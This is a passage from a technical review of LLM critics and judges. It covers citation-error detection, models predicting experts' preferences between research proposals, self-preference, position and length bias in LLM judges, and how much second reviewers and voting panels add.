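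The instructions also determined whether Claude Code used its tools. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper without running any code and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts and found 61.0%, but it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which downloads cited papers as a fixed step, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. A developer who wants a critic to consult a source should therefore build that step into the system, because the critic may not do it just because it can.

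Skepthical's advantage in finding citation errors disappeared on machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models have more prior knowledge of that literature. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Claude planted the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini planted those in the machine-learning papers, so the two sets may differ in other ways too. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 came within two points of Skepthical overall in both fields, and neither difference was statistically significant.

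On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of the objections from most of the stronger systems were clearly false. Across the stronger systems, however, 30% of the mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers and 67% of those to the machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections in both fields.

These percentages are shares of objections, not false rejection rates. They can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer false objections. On the machine-learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9 and its total objections from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

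Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false. This could favour Skepthical over its rivals, and any mistakes the module makes would affect the 30% and 67% figures. A person checked the detection results for only one paper and none of the false objections. Still, mathematical objections are usually specific enough to check, and these results suggest that an author should do so before changing an equation.

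### Choosing between research proposals

The audit excluded questions about whether a paper was important or its experiments were adequate, because these rarely have a clear right answer, but a critic of research plans has to address them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

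At first, two researchers from different pairs preferred the same answer to a question only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that a researcher called strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals. The label for each pair is that one researcher's preference.

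Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do by drawing scores at random from researchers who had rated the same proposals without discussing them with the first researcher. These scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Agreement for the other 18 ranged down to about 41%, and none of them differed clearly from chance.

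Even the 60% might be partly luck. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and at least one of 19 such models would do so about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning, and it rose by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which suggests some real ability.

Baig and colleagues found one reason for the models' poor results. They had told the models, like the human researchers, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models' explanations relied on this anyway in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Like the critics in the debates, the models judged the work against a framing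 they had been given instead of the standard they were supposed to use. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

### Whether expert labels are a fair standard

A model that disagrees with an expert may be right. The labels in *TASTE* are individual opinions, and even the filtered ones conflict with other researchers' scores almost a quarter of the time. The humans also had an advantage in the comparison, because they discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling on their scores, while each model judged alone.

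A simple calculation suggests that noise in the labels does not explain the models' poor results. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers err independently and equally often. If each picks the better proposal with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 77%, q must be about 87%. A perfect judge would then match the labels 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time, still well below the researchers. But the calculation fails if the researchers share mistaken views, because shared mistakes look like agreement.

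The recorded discussions give some idea of what the labels measure. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, or combined them differently. Experiments might eventually settle disagreements about how well a technique works, but they can't settle how much novelty is worth.

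Experimental results provide an alternative standard when they arrive quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the outcome to plan the next one. Models scored higher the less compute they needed to match the best human expert's result on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

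Sherburn's findings are consistent with the results on proposals, because Sherburn tested models that could learn from each experiment, whereas Baig and colleagues asked for a verdict before anyone had done any research. Models may be poor at judging a plan in advance, or the experts' preferences may be a poor guide to which plans would succeed. To find out, somebody would have to carry out a sample of the proposals and compare the results with the models' and the experts' judgments.

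Until then, *TASTE* is a fair test of whether a model can stand in for these researchers, and the models mostly fail it. It is a weaker test of whether they can recognise good research. A developer could still use a critic to answer checkable questions about a research plan, such as whether an earlier paper has already reported the experiment. The people paying for the plan should still decide whether it is worth its cost.

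## Experiments on models judging their own work

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic was the same model as the author and usually accepted too much. This may be partly due to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or its model family's, higher than the quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. The best writer in a group will pick its own answers most often even if it judges everyone fairly.

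### Deserved and undeserved preference

Reference labels can show how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. Each model then judged unlabelled pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with the other models, but its answer was right in 66%.

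The gap of seven points is a net figure, because a judge can also reject its own answer when that answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write it as

net bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − D),

where A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, U is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and D is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. Suppose that in every 100 comparisons DeepSeek-V3 picked 62 of its 66 right answers. To reach 73 it must also have picked 11 of its 34 wrong ones, so U would be 32%. A gate should care most about U, since that is where faulty work gets through.

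*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was deserved. The undeserved part persisted mainly on problems the judge had answered badly. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, used separate "gold judgments" as a stand-in for quality.

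### Whether the early measurements were sound

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the main source of the idea that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. Three models scored summaries, including their own. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2, Claude 2's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and a score under 0.5 meant that GPT-4 had rated its own summary higher. GPT-4 was the best of the three at recognising its own summaries, and all three favoured their own most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. But GPT-4's summary may have deserved the higher rating, so a score under 0.5 doesn't by itself show bias.

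Reference labels solve that problem, but a model that got a mathematics question wrong may still be unable to tell right solutions from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time even without any self-preference. Roytburg's group controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and having the judge compare it with the same competing answer. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

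| Task | Judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The group repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remained, but the results and conclusion make clear that this is the share that disappeared. Half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In the repeat of the 2024 summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than those of other models.

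The effect that remained was mostly in the larger models. Among 11 judges on programming tasks, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest raw rates but the highest rate after the control. That result rests on only 45 programs, because a strong model gives few wrong answers to test. The other model's wrong answer might also have been easier to spot. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer, the results were similar but noisier.

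### Self-preference in pass-or-fail grading

All of these experiments asked a judge to choose between answers or compared the scores it gave them. But a falsifying critic usually sees one piece of work and passes or rejects it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested a much closer task, in which the judge decides whether one output meets one criterion.

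Let O(J, G) be judge J's false acceptance on work by model G, meaning the share of the criteria G failed that J marks as met. The measure of self-preference is

R(J) = O(J, J) / [average of O(J, G) over models G from other families].

R is a judge's leniency towards its own work divided by its leniency towards others' work, so a judge with R = 1 is equally lenient with both. Dividing keeps a generally lenient judge from looking biased towards its own work.

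Twelve models from five families both produced the work and judged it: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, Claude 4.5 and OpenAI (GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b). A program can check the criteria in two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests on 177 problems. The third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical advice on partly subjective criteria.

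On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as judge said that they would pass 128 of them, or 38.0%. For programs from other families its average was 1.9%. This gives a ratio of 20.15. The results for a selection of judges were:

| Judge | False acceptance, own programs | False acceptance, other families' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
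| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The ratio is a poor guide to choosing a critic. GPT-5's ratio is very high partly because GPT-5 judges other models' programs so well. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but passes more than three-quarters of its own failures. Qwen3 235B has the lowest ratio and passes the smallest share of its own failures, yet only 65% of its verdicts were correct, so it must have rejected a lot of sound work.

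GPT-5 is also the best of the twelve at programming, so its mistakes may be harder for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues tested this by counting only the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 12.80), so difficulty probably explains only part of the ratio of 20.

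This can happen without favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when checking the program, and will then see no error. Such repeated mistakes harm a gate as much as favouritism does, but hiding the author's name can only help with favouritism.

The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failures. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B about 11. The HealthBench reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family, which makes self-preference look slightly smaller than it is. Without OpenAI's model in the vote, GPT-5's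 ratio rose to 1.67.

Some HealthBench criteria describe a fault, and the judge decides whether the answer has it. Self-preference was slightly stronger on these criteria than on those that describe a merit, so asking a critic to look for faults does not seem to protect against self-preference.

### Length, familiarity and recognition

Pombal's group also examined whether properties of the work, such as its length, might explain the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the overall ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend. Long programs are harder to check, so a judge may rely more on its first reading of the problem.

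Another possible explanation was familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so writing like a model's own usually has low perplexity for that model. If judges only favored familiar text, they should treat their own work and other models' work alike when both have low perplexity. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, however, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so familiarity may explain most of the effect on those two benchmarks, where it was small to begin with.

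The clearest difference was between the judges' own outputs that they recognised and those they did not. Nine judges also had to say whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they claimed as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and uncertain on IFEval. Mahbub and Feng similarly found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising a wrong answer as one's own and preferring it. Neither result proves that recognition causes the preference, since a judge may claim an answer as its own because it agrees with that answer.

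### Judges that disfavour themselves

Some models judge their own work more harshly than other models' work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own response. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

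A model's bias was the rate at which it picked its own response, minus a baseline. The baseline was how often the model picked a given response when both responses came from other models and were equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

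Seven of the 20 models could not reliably recognise the better of two responses even when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly disfavoured themselves and three did neither.

The baseline probably does not also remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does. Every response in the baseline pairs can be the one whose wins are counted, so a preference for length helps some responses and hurts others, and the average barely changes. A model that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. The cause may not matter much to a developer, since the model would overrate its own work either way.

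Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lenient with its own programs in Pombal's experiment but was the most self-critical model in this one. Self-preference can therefore vary within a single model, so a developer has to measure it on the kind of work the critic will check.

### Labels that say who wrote the work

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the 300 selections one at a time, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models still differed in which sentences they tended to choose, and a simple classifier identified the model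 behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. This fits the idea that undeserved self-preference arises when a judge recognises its own style or repeats its own mistake, since a list of story ingredients offers little chance of either.

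The researchers next matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own. The selection's true source had no measurable effect on the score.

The labels moved scores in both directions. Compared with the unlabelled scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro added 0.30 points for its "own" selections and took off 0.34 for "another" model's, and five other judges did the same to varying degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their "own", while GPT-5.5 only marked down the others. (Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less for its "own".)

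The effect was weaker on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A label may hardly matter when questions have right or wrong answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier verdicts that they described either as its own or as another model's. On seven sets of 500 questions, the description changed the results by at most 0.8 percentage points.

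A system that sends a model's work back to it as "your previous answer" adds this kind of label by design. Removing the label has no drawback. Replacing it with "another model's work" might make the critic stricter, but the critic would then also mark down sound work.

### How well the remedies work

Even when answers are unlabelled, their style can show a judge which one is its own. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose a competing model's correct answer more often. The change affected verdicts more when the judge had written the altered answer than when it had written neither answer, so a loss of quality does not explain the result. Changing the style of programs without changing what they did had a similar effect.

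In a further experiment, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge's preference for its own answer returned, apparently because it chose the answer it agreed with. Disguising the author can therefore remove a preference for familiar wording, but the judge still favors what it believes is right, even when it is mistaken.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces a model's bias toward its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning reduced undeserved preference. With Roytburg's control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. Pombal's group varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned on IFEval and found no reduction in bias. From low to high effort, GPT-5's ratio went from 1.71 to 1.60 and Claude's from 1.56 to 1.63, and both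 changes were well within the margin of error.

Yang, Hu and colleagues told judges to compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before deciding. In four models with a strong bias towards their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average for the other three must have been under 20%. The prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the output doesn't show whether the judges made the five comparisons.

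Judges from other families made the largest difference in Pombal's experiment. When five models from different families voted, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. It did not fall to 1, partly because the judges shared some mistakes and perhaps because GPT-5's errors are harder for any judge to find. The vote did not clearly reduce the ratio on IFEval. A different model from the same company is a doubtful substitute for a judge from another family. GPT-5 passed about 22% of the tests that gpt-oss-120b's programs had failed, more than ten times its rate for tests failed by other families' programs.

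*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to reduce self-preference while the model judges. This requires access to the model's internals. The vectors prevented self-preference in up to 97% of cases but made the judge unstable when its preference for its own work was legitimate. That limits the method's value, because a critic also needs to accept its own work when it is sound.

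Yin's group tested self-debiasing, a remedy that needs no training or access to the model's internals. The judge gives a verdict, looks for signs that a named bias influenced it, and decides again. This improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three models and seven biases. Self-preference was not one of the seven, so the method has not been shown to reduce it. The own-or-other comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 shows only that labelling the first verdict as the judge's own did little harm.

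The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the misleading feature always belonged to the wrong answer in the three tests that Yin and colleagues created. In one of them, wrong answers cited invented authorities and correct answers cited none, so a judge could have scored perfectly by rejecting every answer that cited an authority. Self-debiasing raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on that test from 78.8% to 84.4%, and a warning before the first verdict raised it to 90.6%.

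### Position and length

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position or because it is longer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges for both biases on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. Swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

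The judges that were more accurate on these pairs also changed fewer verdicts. But MiniMax-M2.7, the latest and most accurate of the four releases, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

The researchers tested for length bias by padding answers with harmless filler. The measured bias was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Using several votes from the same judge barely improved accuracy, because the votes tended to repeat the same errors.

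Self-debiasing reduced both biases in most of Yin's tests. Gemma 4 26B chose the right answer over a wordier wrong one 91.6% of the time, up from 76.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict regardless of answer order 91.8% of the time, up from 87.4%, while gpt-oss-120b became slightly less consistent. Claude also got better at resisting wordiness, by 4.6 percentage points when the instructions named the bias but only 0.8 when they asked about "any systematic bias".

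A more dependable remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times. The gate then needs a rule for pairs with no such winner, which would be about one in seven for MiniMax-M2.7.

### What can affect a critic that sees one item

A critic that judges a single proposed change cannot favour the first of two candidates, but the other features these experiments tested can still influence it.

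| Source of bias | Critic sees one item | Judge compares two |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the candidates | cannot occur | changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts |
| Length | self-preference grew with length on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench | filler influenced all the judges to some degree |
| A label naming the author | moved scores by 0.43 points out of 7 | not part of Chae's tests |
| The judge's own work, unlabelled | strong for some judges of code, weak elsewhere | usually stronger than in pass-or-fail grading |

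A developer who shows a critic the old and new refund instructions and asks which is better should ask twice, swapping the order of the two versions. The swap isn't needed if the critic sees both versions but only has to find a sequence of claims that breaks the new rule, because it isn't choosing between them.

To check such a critic for self-preference, a developer can collect changes with known faults, some written by the critic's own model and some by other models, and compare how often the critic accepts each group. The faults should be of similar difficulty, ideally in answers to the same task. The developer should also include sound changes from each model, because a critic that accepts more of its own model's faulty work may just be more likely to accept anything in that model's style, or may have become too lenient overall.

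## Experiments on second reviewers and panels

A developer who doesn't trust one critic's approval of the refund rule can ask the same model to review it again, either in the same conversation or in a new session, or ask a different model. The developer can also change what the reviewer sees, for example by withholding the request that led to the new rule. A second review is useful only if it catches faults that the first one missed without adding too many false objections.

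### A second review by the same model or another

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all of these options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150 errors. Claude and three outside models looked for the errors under ten conditions, with three reviews of each piece per condition, for a total of 900 sessions. Song measured recall and precision against the planted errors.

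| Reviewer | Sees the request | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second round in that conversation | yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
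| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

Starting a fresh session made little difference. Without the request, Claude scored 1.5 points higher in a fresh session than in the conversation where it had written the work, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the request, it scored lower in a fresh session.

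Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was the only option that did significantly worse than a fresh session without the request. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompt told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so its second list could leave out errors it had already reported. But *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) had already found that further rounds produced 62% more false objections while raising recall by eight percentage points. (The later paper says that recall did not improve.) Reviewers that had run out of real errors began to report false ones, and some criticised the earlier discussion instead of the work.

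Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these changes for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. A reviewer can spot a false fact or a contradiction without knowing the request, but a critic of the refund rule still needs the shop's policy.

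Song then counted the errors that at least one of two reviews found when neither reviewer saw the request. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work where every call succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. Claude had also written all the work, so the experiment can't separate the value of a different model from the value of a more capable one.

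There is some evidence that different models produce different findings. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings on average, while Claude and an outside model shared 37% to 46%. All the outside models beat Claude on the tutorials, but a fresh Claude session had the highest F1 on code.

The data have several weaknesses. Song excluded 30 self-review sessions because 92% of their findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Song also excluded 14 failed calls. The remaining 330 Claude records include no raw output to check. Restoring the excluded sessions does not change which option differs significantly from a fresh session.

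The program that matched findings to planted errors may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The study included no clean copies, so it gives no false rejection rates. Roughly seven in ten objections matched no planted error, although some may have identified real faults that nobody had planted.

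### When the second model is weaker

Using a different model as the reviewer can make the result worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without running them, and returned a final version of each.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
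|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's programs, but the revised programs were still slightly worse than those Claude wrote without review. GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own programs but made Claude's worse. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore first consider how good the model is at the task, and then whether it comes from a different company.

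The prompt probably added to the damage by requiring reviewers to return a complete program even if they found nothing wrong. GPT-5.5 once replaced a working method with a new one that failed. A falsifying critic that can only object would not break the program directly, though a false objection might lead the program's author to break it.

### How much an extra vote is worth

A second opinion adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company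 made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies.

A critic that can only accept or reject has just one way to be wrong about a change, so what matters for a panel is whether its members are wrong about the same changes. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. If n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance

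σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes at r = 0.7 are equivalent to 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent votes. Adding more votes hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.4 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) applied it to seven models that checked programs, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 judge configurations that checked product data. Yang and colleagues, who measured position and length bias on the LLMBar test, also took repeated votes from single models on that test and measured how strongly the errors were correlated. This table's effective numbers for their juries come from applying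 the formula to those correlations.

| Study | Panel | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Shu | 7 models | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 votes from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 votes from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 judges was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on tasks like Kohli's.

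Choosing judges from different families sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel the gap was much smaller, and each of the three most similar pairs had judges from different companies. Asking Kohli's judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Incorrect labels can exaggerate these correlations, because judges that all answer correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. Kohli's labels were majority opinions among 100 people, who often disagreed. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of those people agreed, so disputed labels don't explain most of the result.

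### The July 2026 jury experiment

In a study published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy repeated votes added. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example, because the judge was wrong more often than right. If its errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right only about 43% of the time, so the correlation between its errors prevented a loss here.

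Their comparison of predictions with results is more informative. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another set of comparisons. Predictions from a model in which the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item were typically off by 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on the other set. In this model, when r is high, the judge gets some items right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so further votes mostly repeat the first. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

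### Panels against the best single judge

A panel can also do worse than its best member, because weaker judges can outvote the best one. On one of Kohli's tasks, the panel of nine judges was right 77.7% of the time and its best judge 84.2%. On another, the panel and the best judge were equally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A three-model jury in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

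These comparisons somewhat favour the single judge, because researchers pick the best judge after seeing the labels. A developer without labels might pick a worse judge, and a panel protects against that. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members.

Li's group made a panel more accurate by replacing one or two of its strongest judges, which tended to repeat one another's errors, with individually weaker ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and finding the right replacements requires labelled work.

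### Majority, unanimity and veto

A panel needs a rule for turning votes into a decision. Most rules have the form "reject the change if at least k judges object". If k is 1, any judge can veto the change, so approval must be unanimous. If k is more than half the panel, the majority decides. A lower k catches more faults but also rejects more sound work. Jain's group chose k = 4 for a panel of 14.

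Suppose three critics each accept 30% of faulty refund rules and reject 10% of sound ones. The table lists the false acceptance rate first and the false rejection rate second. The last column assumes that all three critics give the same verdict in 70% of cases and decide independently in the rest, so r = 0.7.

| Rule | Independent errors | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
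| Majority must accept | 22% / 3% | 27% / 8% |
| All three must accept | 3% / 27% | 22% / 15% |

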